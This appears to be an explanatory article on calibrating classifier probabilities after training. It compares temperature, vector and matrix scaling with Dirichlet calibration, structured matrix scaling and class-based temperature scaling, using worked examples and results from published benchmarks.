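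A multiplier scales the score of one class, so its effect varies from image to image. When the inputs are log-probabilities, a multiplier of 0.5 replaces the class's probability with its square root before the softmax rescales the probabilities. A probability of 0.81 becomes 0.9, while 0.01 becomes 0.1. The class gains on all the others, and it gains most where the network gave it a low probability. With raw logits, the effect also depends on the sign, because halving lowers a logit of 4 to 2 but raises a logit of −4 to −2.

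An off-diagonal entry in the matrix lets one class's logit change another class's score. Suppose the classes are cat, dog and wolf, and two images have logits (2, 1, −2) and (2, 1, 1). The second image's higher wolf logit might be evidence for dog over cat. Vector scaling can't use that evidence, because the odds of cat against dog depend only on the cat and dog logits, which are the same for both images. If matrix scaling adds 0.3 times the wolf logit to the dog score, the dog score becomes 0.4 for the first image and 1.3 for the second. The odds of cat against dog, originally 2.7 for both images, become 5.0 and 2.0.

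The conditions that hold at the minimum of the log loss show what the fit achieves. Writing yᵢₖ as 1 if image i belongs to class k and 0 otherwise, the slopes are

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial b_k} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (q_{i,k} - y_{i,k}), \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial w_{kj}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (q_{i,k} - y_{i,k})\, z_{i,j}$$

Setting the first slope to zero makes the average predicted probability of each class equal its frequency in the calibration set. Temperature scaling does not guarantee this. Vector scaling sets the second slope to zero only for j = k, which removes any correlation between the errors in a class's probability and that class's logit. Matrix scaling also removes the correlation with every other class's logit.

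These conditions apply only to the calibration images, and they can cause problems when few of those images belong to a given class. If a class is missing from the calibration set, the fit drives its probability towards zero, and a test image of that class would have a very large log loss. With 50 labelled images per class on ImageNet, drawing a tenth of all the images at random for calibration would leave about five of the 1,000 classes with none.

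Berta and colleagues extended their two-class result to work out when matrix scaling is exact. They subtract the mean logit from each image's logits and assume that the results follow a multivariate normal distribution within each class. Bayes' rule then gives a correction that contains both logits and products of pairs of logits. If every class has the same covariance matrix, the products cancel, leaving matrix scaling.

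Adding symmetry to this model reduces it to a single temperature. Suppose the logits vary equally in every direction, belonging to a class raises that class's logit by the same amount for every class, and all classes are equally common. The matrix then acts as one multiplier and the offsets vanish. If the classes differ only in how common they are, each offset equals the logarithm of the class's frequency. CIFAR and ImageNet have equally common classes, so they don't need offsets for this reason.

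### Changing the predicted class

Unlike temperature scaling, vector and matrix scaling can change which class the network predicts. For example, an image with logits (3.0, 2.6, 0) has probabilities 0.58, 0.39 and 0.03. With multipliers (0.4, 0.5, 0.5) and no offsets, vector scaling turns the logits into (1.2, 1.3, 0). The probabilities become 0.42, 0.46 and 0.13, so the predicted class changes from class 1 to class 2.

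A changed prediction can be an improvement. In the ten-example case from Silva Filho and colleagues, the ideal correction raised the number of correct answers from four to six, and temperature scaling could not make it. A common multiplier of 2 with a separate offset for each class can. It squares the probabilities, multiplies them by 1, 27 and 18, and rescales:

| Network's output | Squared and multiplied | Rescaled | True frequencies |
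|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.1, 0.0) | (0.81, 0.27, 0) | (0.75, 0.25, 0) | (3/4, 1/4, 0) |
| (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) | (0.36, 1.08, 0.72) | (0.17, 0.50, 0.33) | (1/6, 1/2, 1/3) |

This removes all the calibration error and lowers the Brier score from 0.71 to 0.52. A perfect fit is expected because the data contain only two distinct outputs. With thousands of distinct outputs, the same flexibility also lets the correction fit noise in the calibration set and change correct predictions to incorrect ones.

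### Why only a temperature keeps every prediction

One might hope for a choice of W and b that is more flexible than a temperature but still never changes the predicted class. Mattei and Loureiro proved that there is none. If the largest entry of Wz + b is in the same position as the largest entry of z for every possible z, then

$$W = \beta I + \mathbf{1}\alpha^\top, \qquad b = \gamma\mathbf{1}, \qquad \beta > 0$$

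where I is the identity matrix, **1** is a column of ones, α is any vector and γ is any number. The new score of class k is therefore βzₖ plus a quantity that is the same for every class. The softmax cancels that quantity, which leaves temperature scaling with T = 1/β.

The proof relies on ties: if two classes share the largest logit, they must also share the largest new score. A slight change to the logits can put either class ahead, and that class must then have the largest new score too. Because a linear map is continuous, the two new scores must be equal at the tie.

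Start with all logits at zero. Every class is tied and the new scores are just the offsets, so the offsets must all be equal. Next, set the cat and dog logits to 1 and the rest to 0. The new cat and dog scores must be equal:

$$w_{cc} + w_{cd} = w_{dc} + w_{dd}$$

Now raise the truck logit to 1 as well. Cat and dog are still tied, so

$$w_{cc} + w_{cd} + w_{ct} = w_{dc} + w_{dd} + w_{dt}$$

Subtracting the first equation from the second leaves w_ct = w_dt, so the truck logit adds the same amount to the cat score as to the dog score. The same argument works for any three classes, so the off-diagonal entries in column j of W all equal a single value, αⱼ. The first equation then becomes w_cc − α_c = w_dd − α_d, so the diagonal entry minus αⱼ is the same number, β, in every column. β must be positive, because a class that alone has a logit of 1 must still have the highest score.

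Mattei and Loureiro state the same result for maps that are linear in the log-probabilities, but their version needs at least three classes. With two classes, a correction that sets the odds of class 1 to 2p₁²/p₂ is linear in the log-probabilities. It gives even odds when p₁ = 0.5, so it never changes the prediction. But it turns a probability of 0.8 for class 1 into 0.86 and a probability of 0.8 for class 2 into 0.91, whereas temperature scaling would change both to the same value.

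The theorem implies that any method that is more flexible than temperature scaling and keeps all predictions must be nonlinear. Mattei and Loureiro also see the theorem as a reason why temperature scaling is so hard to beat, since a linear correction can adjust only the temperature once accuracy is fixed. This argument matters only if the changed predictions do harm. The theorem guarantees that any other linear correction will change the prediction for some possible logits, but it doesn't determine how many real images have such logits or whether the new predictions are worse.

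In the CalArena benchmark, Berta and colleagues found that vector scaling raised accuracy by an average of 0.62 percentage points (95% confidence interval ±0.47) across 20 multi-class image experiments, while matrix scaling lowered it by 4.39 points (±3.62). On ImageNet, vector scaling lowered accuracy by 0.11 points. Changed predictions can therefore explain part of the damage from matrix scaling, but not why temperature scaling performs about as well as vector scaling. Mattei and Loureiro themselves call the reason for temperature scaling's good performance an open question.

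### The 2017 comparison

Guo and colleagues compared the three corrections on 15 combinations of network and image dataset. Besides CIFAR and ImageNet, they used photographs of 200 bird species, photographs of 196 kinds of car, and house numbers from street images. The table gives the ECE on the test images:

| Dataset and network | Uncorrected | Temperature | Vector | Matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
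| CIFAR-10, ResNet-110 | 4.60% | 0.83% | 0.88% | 1.00% |
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet-40 | 3.28% | 0.33% | 0.41% | 0.41% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-110 | 16.53% | 1.26% | 1.32% | 25.49% |
| CIFAR-100, DenseNet-40 | 10.37% | 1.18% | 1.09% | 21.87% |
| Birds, ResNet-50 | 9.19% | 1.85% | 3.00% | 21.13% |
| ImageNet, DenseNet-161 | 6.28% | 1.99% | 2.24% | did not converge |
| ImageNet, ResNet-152 | 5.48% | 1.86% | 2.23% | did not converge |

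Matrix scaling worked with ten classes but failed with a hundred or more. On CIFAR-100, it made the ResNet's calibration worse and raised its test error from 27.8% to 38.8%. Guo and colleagues attributed this to the number of parameters. They expected any correction with tens of thousands of parameters to overfit a small calibration set, even with regularisation (penalties on large parameter values). Later methods that keep the full matrix but use better-designed penalties have cast doubt on that prediction.

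Vector scaling came close to temperature scaling everywhere, but it had the lower ECE in only two of the 15 image experiments. This became the standard argument for using a single parameter. The log losses from the same experiments are less one-sided:

| Dataset and network | Uncorrected | Temperature | Vector | Matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-110 | 0.329 | 0.210 | 0.209 | 0.205 |
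| CIFAR-10, DenseNet-40 | 0.223 | 0.175 | 0.176 | 0.176 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-110 | 1.498 | 1.044 | 1.049 | 2.564 |
| CIFAR-100, DenseNet-40 | 1.013 | 0.903 | 0.901 | 1.964 |
| ImageNet, DenseNet-161 | 0.934 | 0.889 | 0.888 | did not converge |
| ImageNet, ResNet-152 | 0.896 | 0.866 | 0.874 | did not converge |

Vector scaling had a lower log loss than temperature scaling in seven of the 15 image experiments. For the ResNet on CIFAR-10, matrix scaling had the highest ECE of the three corrections but the lowest log loss. ECE doesn't measure improvements in the probabilities of lower-ranked classes, which is where many of the extra parameters act. But most of these differences are tiny, and Guo and colleagues reported a single figure for each experiment, without error bars. Their results support a tie between temperature and vector scaling better than a win for either.

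Guo and colleagues explained the tie by reporting that the vector fitted by vector scaling had "nearly constant entries", which made it equivalent to a single multiplier. They concluded that miscalibration is "intrinsically low dimensional", but did not print the fitted values or say how much the entries varied. The equivalence was only approximate, since vector scaling raised the test error of a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-100 from 28.0% to 28.45%, and a single temperature would have left it unchanged. Their explanation also covers only the multipliers, and differences between the offsets could have changed those predictions.

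Later fits suggest that the finding depends on the network. In *Structured Matrix Scaling*, Berta and colleagues refitted the corrections to a public collection of predictions from the same kinds of network. For a ResNet-110 on CIFAR-100, temperature scaling lowered the log loss by 0.602 and vector scaling by 0.598, so the extra parameters did not help. For LeNet, a small, older network, temperature scaling lowered it by 0.134 and vector scaling by 0.266. A single temperature achieved only about half the improvement of vector scaling there, which is hard to reconcile with miscalibration that has only one dimension.

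In the refit, matrix scaling raised the log loss of the CIFAR-100 ResNet by 35, compared with about 1 in the original 2017 experiment. This may be because the newer solver came closer to the minimum loss on the calibration set. When a correction has enough parameters to fit nearly every calibration image, approaching that minimum makes its predictions ever more confident, and confident errors on test images can raise the log loss without limit.

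### Raw logits and log-probabilities

Logits and log-probabilities differ by a constant added to all of an image's logits. The constant has no effect on temperature scaling, but vector scaling multiplies it by a different number for each class. If one adds c to every logit, the log-odds between classes i and j after vector scaling change by

$$(a_i - a_j)\,c$$

The image with logits (3.0, 2.6, 0) shows how much this can matter. All three rows of the following table start from the same probabilities, (0.58, 0.39, 0.03), and use the same multipliers, (0.4, 0.5, 0.5):

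| Added to each logit | Input | After the multipliers | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3.54 (gives log-probabilities) | (−0.54, −0.94, −3.54) | (−0.22, −0.47, −1.77) | 0.50, 0.39, 0.11 |
| 0 | (3.0, 2.6, 0) | (1.2, 1.3, 0) | 0.42, 0.46, 0.13 |
| 10 | (13.0, 12.6, 10.0) | (5.2, 6.3, 5.0) | 0.21, 0.62, 0.17 |

The constant alone determines whether the classifier predicts class 1 or class 2. *Rethinking Post-Hoc Calibration in Semantic Segmentation* (2026), which applies these corrections to each point of a three-dimensional image, gives the conditions for avoiding this problem. Vector scaling is unaffected by the constant only if all its multipliers are equal, which reduces it to a temperature plus one offset per class. Matrix scaling is unaffected if every row of W has the same sum. The other remedy is to convert the logits to a standard form before fitting, so that the same set of probabilities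 always gives the same inputs.

Berta and colleagues tested the effect by fitting each correction to three kinds of input:

- the raw logits
- the raw logits minus the logarithm of the sum of their exponentials, which equals the log-probabilities but avoids rounding them
- the logarithms of stored, rounded probabilities.

The constant would explain any difference between the raw logits and the unrounded log-probabilities, and rounding would explain any difference between the unrounded and rounded log-probabilities. Rounding can matter because very confident predictions may be stored as exactly 0 or 1.

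In the 20 multi-class image experiments, the choice of input made no clear difference to any of the corrections. In the eight ImageNet experiments, it made no difference to temperature scaling, as expected from the algebra, and rounding had no measurable effect on vector scaling. But vector scaling did much worse when fitted to raw logits than to log-probabilities, and the raw-logit version never improved the Brier score over no correction.

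Both versions have 2,000 parameters and include temperature scaling as a special case, so the version that failed could have done as well as temperature scaling if the fit had chosen different parameters. Berta and colleagues suggest that the fit went wrong because the multipliers also act on the constant, which varies from image to image and doesn't affect the network's probabilities. With 1,000 multipliers, the fit can match accidental patterns in that constant in many ways. In principle, the constant could carry useful information about the image that the softmax discards, but these experiments showed no benefit from keeping it.

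With log-probabilities as input, vector scaling avoids the failure but is still not a good choice for ImageNet. Averaged over the eight experiments, it left the Brier score unchanged and raised the log loss by 0.043, while temperature scaling lowered the log loss by 0.040.

Guo and colleagues had fitted vector scaling to raw logits on ImageNet, and it did reduce the log loss of both networks. Their remark about nearly constant entries could explain the difference between the two results. When the multipliers are almost equal, aᵢ − aⱼ is close to zero and the constant has little effect. It is unclear why the multipliers would have stayed closer together in 2017, because the studies used different solvers and partly different networks. A solver that starts with equal multipliers and stops early would produce that pattern.

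## Dirichlet calibration and structured matrix scaling: many parameters under penalties

Matrix scaling fails on CIFAR-100, where it has about twice as many free parameters as there are calibration images. A penalty can constrain these parameters by adding a term to the log loss that grows with their size. A parameter then moves away from zero only if that improves the fit by more than it increases the penalty. In 2017, Guo and colleagues doubted that any penalty would be enough for tens of thousands of parameters. Dirichlet calibration, published in 2019, and structured matrix scaling, published in 2026, both keep the full matrix and use penalties to constrain it.

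### The Dirichlet assumption

Kull, Kängsepp and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond temperature scaling*, start with an assumption about the network's outputs. They take all the images of one class and treat their probability vectors as draws from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over sets of positive numbers that sum to one. For class i, its density at an output vector p is

$$f_i(p) = \frac{1}{B(\alpha_i)} \prod_{j=1}^{K} p_j^{\alpha_{ij}-1}$$

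The parameters αᵢⱼ are positive, and the constant B(αᵢ) makes the density integrate to one. The larger αᵢⱼ is relative to the other parameters of class i, the more probability the classifier tends to assign to class j for images of class i.

Bayes' rule then gives the ideal correction. One multiplies each class's density by the frequency of the class, πᵢ, and rescales the results to sum to one. The logarithm of the product is

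$$\log\bigl(\pi_i f_i(p)\bigr) = \sum_{j=1}^{K} (\alpha_{ij}-1)\log p_j + \log\pi_i - \log B(\alpha_i)$$

Dirichlet calibration computes softmax(W log p + b), where each class's score is a weighted sum of the log-probabilities plus an offset. This is matrix scaling with log-probabilities as input, or equivalently logistic regression with the K log-probabilities as features.

Suppose cats, dogs and wolves are equally common, with Dirichlet parameters (3, 1, 1) for cats, (1, 3, 1) for dogs and (1, 2, 3) for wolves. The 2 means that wolf images tend to receive some probability for "dog". The three densities are 12p₁², 12p₂² and 60p₂p₃²:

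| Network's output (cat, dog, wolf) | Densities | Corrected probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 0.5, 0.4) | 0.12, 3.00, 4.80 | (0.015, 0.379, 0.606) |
| (0.5, 0.1, 0.4) | 3.00, 0.12, 0.96 | (0.735, 0.029, 0.235) |

The network gives "wolf" a probability of 0.4 both times, but the correction raises it to 0.61 when "dog" is the main alternative and lowers it to 0.24 when "cat" is. If the wolf parameters were (1, 1, 3) instead, W would be twice the identity matrix and the offsets would be equal, which is temperature scaling with T = 0.5.

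Real outputs don't have to follow Dirichlet distributions for the method to work. Kull and colleagues proved that every choice of W and b corresponds to some set of Dirichlet parameters and class frequencies, so the assumption doesn't restrict the correction. They fit W and b directly by minimizing log loss, without estimating the distributions. With two classes, the method becomes beta calibration, an earlier method with separate multipliers for log p and log(1 − p).

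The fitted matrix can also show which classes the network confuses. Adding a constant to a column of W doesn't change the calibrated probabilities, so one can subtract the smallest entry in each column and read the remaining positive entries as adjustments. For one network that reads house numbers, the entry linking the score of digit 2 to the probability of digit 8 was 0.63. This raised the probability of a 2 whenever the network gave an 8 a high probability, and 26 fewer 2s were misclassified as 8s after the correction.

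### A penalty that leaves the diagonal free

For deep networks, Kull and colleagues add two terms to the log loss:

$$\text{log loss} + \frac{\lambda}{K(K-1)}\sum_{i \ne j} w_{ij}^2 + \frac{\mu}{K}\sum_{i} b_i^2$$

Off-diagonal and intercept regularisation (ODIR) penalises the off-diagonal entries and the offsets with separate strengths, λ and μ, because the entries multiply the inputs while the offsets are added to the scores. It does not penalise the diagonal, so even with very large λ and μ, the method keeps a separate multiplier for each class rather than shrinking to a single temperature.

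The penalty strengths λ and μ have to be chosen using data. Kull and colleagues split the calibration set into five parts, fitted the correction five times, leaving out a different part each time, and chose the strengths with the lowest loss on the omitted parts. They then averaged the predictions of the five fits. Trying many combinations this way multiplies the fitting time.

### The 2019 experiments

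The first set of experiments used 21 datasets from the UCI repository, a public collection of mostly small datasets, and 11 kinds of classifier, including logistic regression, naive Bayes and random forests. With so few classes, between 3 and 15, an ordinary penalty on squared parameters was enough. The table gives each method's average rank by log loss over the 231 combinations, where lower is better. The methods marked "per class" correct each class's probability separately and then rescale:

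| Method | Average rank |
|---|---|
| Dirichlet calibration | 2.25 |
| Beta calibration, per class | 2.92 |
| Equal-width bins, per class | 3.54 |
| Isotonic regression (a rising step function), per class | 4.48 |
| Temperature scaling | 4.61 |
| Equal-count bins, per class | 4.66 |
| No correction | 5.54 |

Dirichlet calibration also ranked first on accuracy and the Brier score, though isotonic regression ranked better on top-label ECE.

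The poor rank of temperature scaling is somewhat suspect. On a six-class dataset of satellite images, naive Bayes had a log loss of 3.87. Temperature scaling left it unchanged, while Dirichlet calibration lowered it to 0.36. But a very high temperature gives every class a probability of about 1/6, for a log loss of about log 6, or 1.79, so a solver that found the best temperature should have done at least about that well. For naive Bayes, the log loss after temperature scaling was above log K, where K is the number of classes, on eight of the 20 datasets with results. This suggests that the fit failed, much as it did in the original public code, and that the table exaggerates the advantage of Dirichlet calibration over a single temperature.

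Kull and colleagues then tested calibration methods on 14 deep networks trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and photographs of house numbers. With the ODIR penalty, matrix scaling on raw logits had the best average rank by log loss. It beat temperature scaling on several of the 100-class networks, where it fits 10,100 parameters, which was evidence against the 2017 prediction. Dirichlet calibration with the same penalty ranked second, but its advantage over temperature scaling was not statistically significant.

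The extra parameters can correct miscalibration that temperature scaling leaves behind. For a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10, Kull and colleagues drew 10,000 sets of artificial labels from the predicted probabilities and computed the ECE of each set. A calibrated network's ECE on the real labels should be typical of these values. After temperature scaling, 1.7% of the artificial sets had a higher top-label ECE than the real labels, but fewer than 0.01% had a higher error when it was averaged over the probabilities of all ten classes. Dirichlet calibration raised the second figure to 1.6%, a clear improvement that still suggests some miscalibration.

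On many of the deep networks, however, the fitted Dirichlet correction was very close to temperature scaling. The penalty partly explains this, since it pulls the off-diagonal entries and offsets towards zero. But the diagonal entries were free to vary, so the penalty can't explain why they were nearly equal. Kull and colleagues left open which architectures and training methods produce networks that need only a temperature.

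They also set the off-diagonal entries to zero after fitting matrix scaling, to test whether those entries mattered. On six of the 14 networks the log loss changed by less than 0.0001, so the penalty had already removed almost all of their effect. On the other eight the log loss got worse. Matrix scaling had a lower log loss than vector scaling on all eight, and it still did when they retrained seven of the networks on new splits of the data.

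### Why the ideal correction can be quadratic

In *Structured Matrix Scaling*, Berta and colleagues justify the matrix with the previous section's argument from normally distributed logits. Such logits arise if the inputs of each class follow a multivariate normal distribution and the logits are linear functions of the inputs.

Let z be the centred logits (an image's logits minus their average), with mean mᵢ and covariance matrix Sᵢ in class i. By Bayes' rule, the log-probability of class i is, up to a term shared by all classes,

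$$-\tfrac{1}{2}(z-m_i)^\top S_i^{+}(z-m_i) - \tfrac{1}{2}\log|S_i|_{+} + \log \pi_i$$

Centred logits always sum to zero, so Sᵢ has no ordinary inverse or nonzero determinant. The plus signs mark the generalised versions that take their place. Multiplying out the brackets gives

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\,z^\top S_i^{+} z + m_i^\top S_i^{+} z + c_i$$

where cᵢ collects everything that doesn't depend on z. The middle term is a weighted sum of the logits, as in matrix scaling, and cᵢ is an offset. The quadratic term contains the squares and products of logits that matrix scaling can't represent. It cancels when the covariance matrix is the same for every class.

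With two classes the effect of unequal spread is easy to see. Take two equally common classes whose logits have means of 2 and −2, with a variance of 8 in class 1 and 4 in class 2. The exact correction is

$$P(\text{class 1} \mid z) = \sigma(0.0625z^2 + 0.75z - 0.10)$$

At a logit of 6, the network gives class 1 a probability of 0.9975, and the correction raises it to 0.9987. At a logit of −6, the network gives class 2 the same 0.9975, but the correction lowers it to 0.91, because class 1 is spread widely enough to produce some very negative logits. Platt scaling with a multiplier of 0.75 and an offset of 2.15 would match both corrected values, but at a logit of zero it would give class 1 a probability of 0.90 instead of the correct 0.48.

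A full quadratic correction has K³ + K² + K parameters, which is 1,110 for ten classes and more than a million for a hundred. Berta and colleagues judged the risk of overfitting too high, so their multi-class method uses a matrix but leaves out the quadratic terms.

Under the Dirichlet assumption, by contrast, matrix scaling on log-probabilities is exact regardless of how widely each class is spread. Real networks may not satisfy either assumption. The two derivations give a reason to try the full matrix, but only experiments can show whether the gain outweighs the overfitting.

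### Structured matrix scaling step by step

Structured matrix scaling treats temperature scaling as the default and penalises every departure from it. The procedure starts with an ordinary temperature, fitted with the Laplace smoothing described earlier. Let u be the log-probabilities after this step. The correction is then

$$q = \text{softmax}\bigl((I + \text{diag}(v) + M)\,u + b\bigr)$$

Here I is the identity matrix, v holds one adjustment for each class's multiplier, M holds the off-diagonal entries, and b holds the offsets. If v, M and b are all zero, the result is temperature scaling. The fit minimises

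$$\text{log loss} + \frac{K}{n}\|v\|^2 + \frac{K}{n}\|b\|^2 + \frac{K(K-1)}{n}\|M\|^2$$

where n is the number of calibration examples and ‖·‖² is the sum of squares. The problem remains convex.

Fitting the temperature first puts the logits of all classifiers on a similar scale. Without this step, if one network's logits were ten times as large as another's, the same entry in M would change its scores ten times as much for the same penalty. A penalty suited to a less confident network would then be too weak for a very confident one.

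The penalties matter less relative to the log loss as the calibration set grows. Multiplying the whole expression by n turns the log loss into a total over all calibration examples, which grows as examples are added, while the penalties become K‖v‖², K‖b‖² and K(K−1)‖M‖², which do not. With ten classes, an off-diagonal entry of 0.3 adds 90 × 0.09 = 8.1 to the penalty. To be worth including, it must lower the log loss by an average of 0.016 per example if there are 500 examples, but by only 0.0016 if there are 5,000. With a hundred classes, the same entry adds 891, or 0.18 per example with 5,000 examples, while a change of 0.3 in one class's multiplier adds only 9. Small adjustments add little because the penalty squares them, so an entry of 0.03 adds a hundredth as much as one of 0.3.

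As the number of classes grows, this penalty on each off-diagonal entry gets stronger and the ODIR penalty gets weaker. The table gives the number that multiplies each squared parameter when there are 5,000 calibration examples:

| Penalty | 10 classes | 100 classes |
|---|---|---|
| Structured, multipliers and offsets | 0.002 | 0.02 |
| Structured, off-diagonal entries | 0.018 | 1.98 |
| ODIR with λ = 0.001, off-diagonal entries | 0.00001 | 0.0000001 |

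Cross-validation can compensate by choosing a larger λ, but a fixed λ gives the least protection where there are the most parameters.

Structured vector scaling is the same method without M. It has 2K parameters, like ordinary vector scaling, but falls back on a single temperature when data are scarce.

Berta and colleagues also looked for better penalty strengths. They divided 65 tabular datasets into 33 for an automated search and 32 for checking the result. The search varied the weight of each penalty and how it depended on n and on the number of parameters. Penalties that grew with the number of parameters generally did better than ones that shrank, which is evidence against the ODIR formula. The best settings beat the simple formula above on the 33 search datasets but performed about the same as it on the other 32, so they kept the simple formula, which needs no cross-validation.

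### The tabular study

The main test used the 1,365 multi-class experiments on tabular data that also exposed the fault in the old temperature scaling code. The table gives the average change in test loss relative to no correction, so negative numbers are improvements:

| Method | Log loss | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | −0.0148 | −0.0024 |
| Vector scaling, no penalty | −0.0053 | −0.0032 |
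| Structured vector scaling | −0.0174 | −0.0034 |
| Matrix scaling, no penalty | +0.0642 | +0.0018 |
| Dirichlet calibration | −0.0089 | −0.0023 |
| Structured matrix scaling | −0.0210 | −0.0046 |

As the number of parameters rose from one to 2K to K(K+1), log loss got worse without penalties but improved at each step with the structured penalties. Matrix scaling without a penalty made log loss worse on almost half the datasets. Structured matrix scaling reduced log loss by about 40% more than temperature scaling did, and the Brier score by nearly twice as much.

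In the experiments, the calibration predictions came from eight-fold cross-validation on nine-tenths of each dataset, so nearly all the data was available for fitting the correction. A small held-out set would support fewer extra parameters. The same predictions were also used for early stopping and for choosing each model's settings, which may have made them look slightly better than predictions on new data.

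Results for different models on the same dataset are not independent, so Berta and colleagues averaged them within each dataset before testing for significance. They ranked the methods on each of the 65 datasets, used a Friedman test to check whether the ranks differed, and compared pairs of methods with a Nemenyi test, which corrects for the number of comparisons. By log loss, structured matrix scaling was significantly better than every other method, while structured vector scaling did not differ significantly from Dirichlet calibration or from unpenalized vector and matrix scaling.

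Structured vector scaling and unpenalised matrix scaling tied in rank, despite average changes of −0.0174 and +0.0642. This is possible because ranks ignore the size of a loss. A method that does well on half the datasets and very badly on the rest can have a middling rank and a very poor average. For someone with a single classifier to correct, the risk of a very bad result matters at least as much as the rank.

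The result for Dirichlet calibration is less conclusive, because Berta and colleagues fixed its penalty strengths at 0.001 instead of choosing them by cross-validation. They did this to save time, since even a single fit took about 70 times as long as structured matrix scaling. For one ResNet-110 on CIFAR-100, Dirichlet calibration lowered the log loss by 0.598 when Kull and colleagues tuned the strengths, but raised it by 0.400 with the fixed value. The study is therefore strong evidence that structured matrix scaling works without tuning, but weaker evidence that its penalty is better than a well-tuned ODIR.

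### Older and newer tabular models

In CalArena, Berta and colleagues repeated the comparison on 520 experiments with the same 65 datasets and eight classical models, and added 84 experiments with newer models, including foundation models pretrained for tabular data. The table again gives average changes in test loss:

| Method | Log loss, classical | Brier score, classical | Log loss, newer | Brier score, newer |
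|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | −0.0023 | −0.0041 | −0.0005 | +0.0002 |
| Vector scaling, no penalty | −0.0059 | −0.0050 | +0.0259 | 0.0000 |
| Structured vector scaling | −0.0181 | −0.0052 | −0.0006 | −0.0002 |
| Matrix scaling, no penalty | +0.0727 | +0.0004 | +0.0318 | +0.0006 |
| Dirichlet calibration | −0.0120 | −0.0036 | +0.0086 | +0.0001 |
| Structured matrix scaling | −0.0216 | −0.0063 | −0.0011 | −0.0002 |

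On the classical models, structured matrix scaling improved the log loss by about as much as in the earlier study. Temperature scaling improved it by much less than before, but the 95% confidence interval was ±0.034, so a few experiments could account for the drop. On the Brier score, which is less sensitive to such cases, temperature scaling's improvement was about two-thirds that of structured matrix scaling.

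On the newer models, structured matrix scaling lowered the log loss by only 0.0011, about a twentieth of its effect on the classical models, and its change in Brier score was indistinguishable from zero. Penalties still mattered, because the unpenalised versions made the predictions worse.

The number of classes also matters. Berta and colleagues compared structured matrix scaling on the classical models with spline calibration, which fits a smooth curve to each class's probability separately. Spline calibration had the better Brier score on more than half of the datasets with three classes. Structured matrix scaling compared more favourably once they included datasets with four, five and six classes. They left the full matrix out of the ImageNet experiments because fitting it would take too long, but structured vector scaling remains practical there.

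## Class-based temperature scaling: one temperature per class

Class-based temperature scaling gives each class its own temperature and uses no offsets. Two different methods go by this name. The per-logit form divides each logit by the temperature of its own class:

$$q_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j/T_j}}$$

The predicted-class form finds the class m with the largest logit and divides all the logits by that class's temperature:

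$$q_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T_m}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j/T_m}}, \qquad m = \arg\max_j z_j$$

The per-logit form is vector scaling with zero offsets and multipliers 1/Tₖ, so it can change the predicted class. The predicted-class form can't, because it applies ordinary temperature scaling to each image. This form isn't linear, because the temperature jumps whenever the predicted class changes, so Mattei and Loureiro's theorem doesn't rule it out.

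Suppose the temperatures are 2 for cat, 1.25 for dog and 1 for truck. The two forms then treat a pair of images as follows, with probabilities in the order cat, dog, truck:

| Logits | Uncorrected | Per-logit form | Predicted-class form |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 2.5, 0) | 0.60, 0.37, 0.03 | 0.35, 0.57, 0.08 | 0.50, 0.39, 0.11 |
| (2.5, 3, 0) | 0.37, 0.60, 0.03 | 0.22, 0.71, 0.06 | 0.38, 0.57, 0.05 |

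On the first image, the per-logit form halves the cat logit but reduces the dog logit by only a fifth, so the prediction changes to "dog". On the second, it raises the confidence in "dog" from 0.60 to 0.71 even though the dog temperature is above 1, because the cat logit shrinks by more. In the predicted-class form, a temperature above 1 always lowers confidence.

Temperatures fitted for one form can't be used in the other. The earlier network is always 80% confident but is right 70% of the time when it predicts "cat" and 90% when it predicts "dog". The predicted-class form corrects both groups of predictions with temperatures of 1.64 for cat and 0.63 for dog. The per-logit form, applied to log-probabilities, corrects them equally well with 0.68 for cat and 1.37 for dog. Log-probabilities are negative, so dividing a class's log-probability by a temperature below 1 lowers that class's probability.

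The predicted-class form can change probabilities abruptly when the top two logits are nearly tied. With the temperatures in the table, an image with logits (2.51, 2.50, 0) gets a truck probability of 0.125. Swapping the first two logits changes each by only 0.01 but halves the truck probability to 0.063.

### Which paper uses which form

Zhao, Chen and Oymak (2020), in *On the Role of Dataset Quality and Heterogeneity in Model Confidence*, use the predicted-class form. They sort the calibration images by predicted class rather than true class, because a new image's temperature must be chosen without knowing its true class.

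Frenkel and Goldberger (2021), in *Network Calibration by Class-based Temperature Scaling*, base their method on the observation that calibration error differs between classes. Frenkel and Goldberger's method is the per-logit form, according to the formula in *Scaling of Class-wise Training Losses for Post-hoc Calibration* (Jung, Seo and colleagues, 2023). Jung and colleagues compared four temperature methods on ten networks, and this one changed the accuracy of all ten, by between −0.27 and +0.68 percentage points. Frenkel and Goldberger say only that it keeps accuracy "in almost all cases", whereas the predicted-class form would keep it in every case.

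The abbreviation CTS refers to three different methods. Zhao and colleagues use it for the predicted-class form, and Jung and colleagues use it for the per-logit form. Frenkel and Goldberger (2022) use it in *Calibration of Medical Imaging Classification Systems with Weight Scaling* for a method whose temperature depends on the confidence rather than the class.

### Fitting the temperatures

Fitting the predicted-class form by log loss means dividing the calibration images into K groups by predicted class and fitting an ordinary temperature to each group. Together, these K searches take about as much computation as fitting a single temperature to the whole calibration set.

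The per-logit form needs a joint fit, since every temperature affects every image. The curvature of one image's log loss with respect to 1/Tₖ is

$$z_k^2\, q_k (1 - q_k)$$

An image helps determine the temperature of class k only if the network gives that class a probability well away from 0 and 1. For example, a picture of a dog that the network half mistakes for a cat affects the cat temperature, but a picture of a truck usually has almost no effect on it. Jung and colleagues fitted all the temperatures together by minimising log loss with L-BFGS, a standard gradient-based optimiser. This gave a higher ECE than a single temperature on nine of their ten networks.

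Another option is to minimise calibration error directly. In *Network Calibration by Temperature Scaling based on the Predicted Confidence* (2022), Frenkel and Goldberger divided the calibration images into equal-sized bins by confidence and looked for the temperature at which each bin's average confidence equals its accuracy. A grid search can find this temperature, but a binary search is faster.

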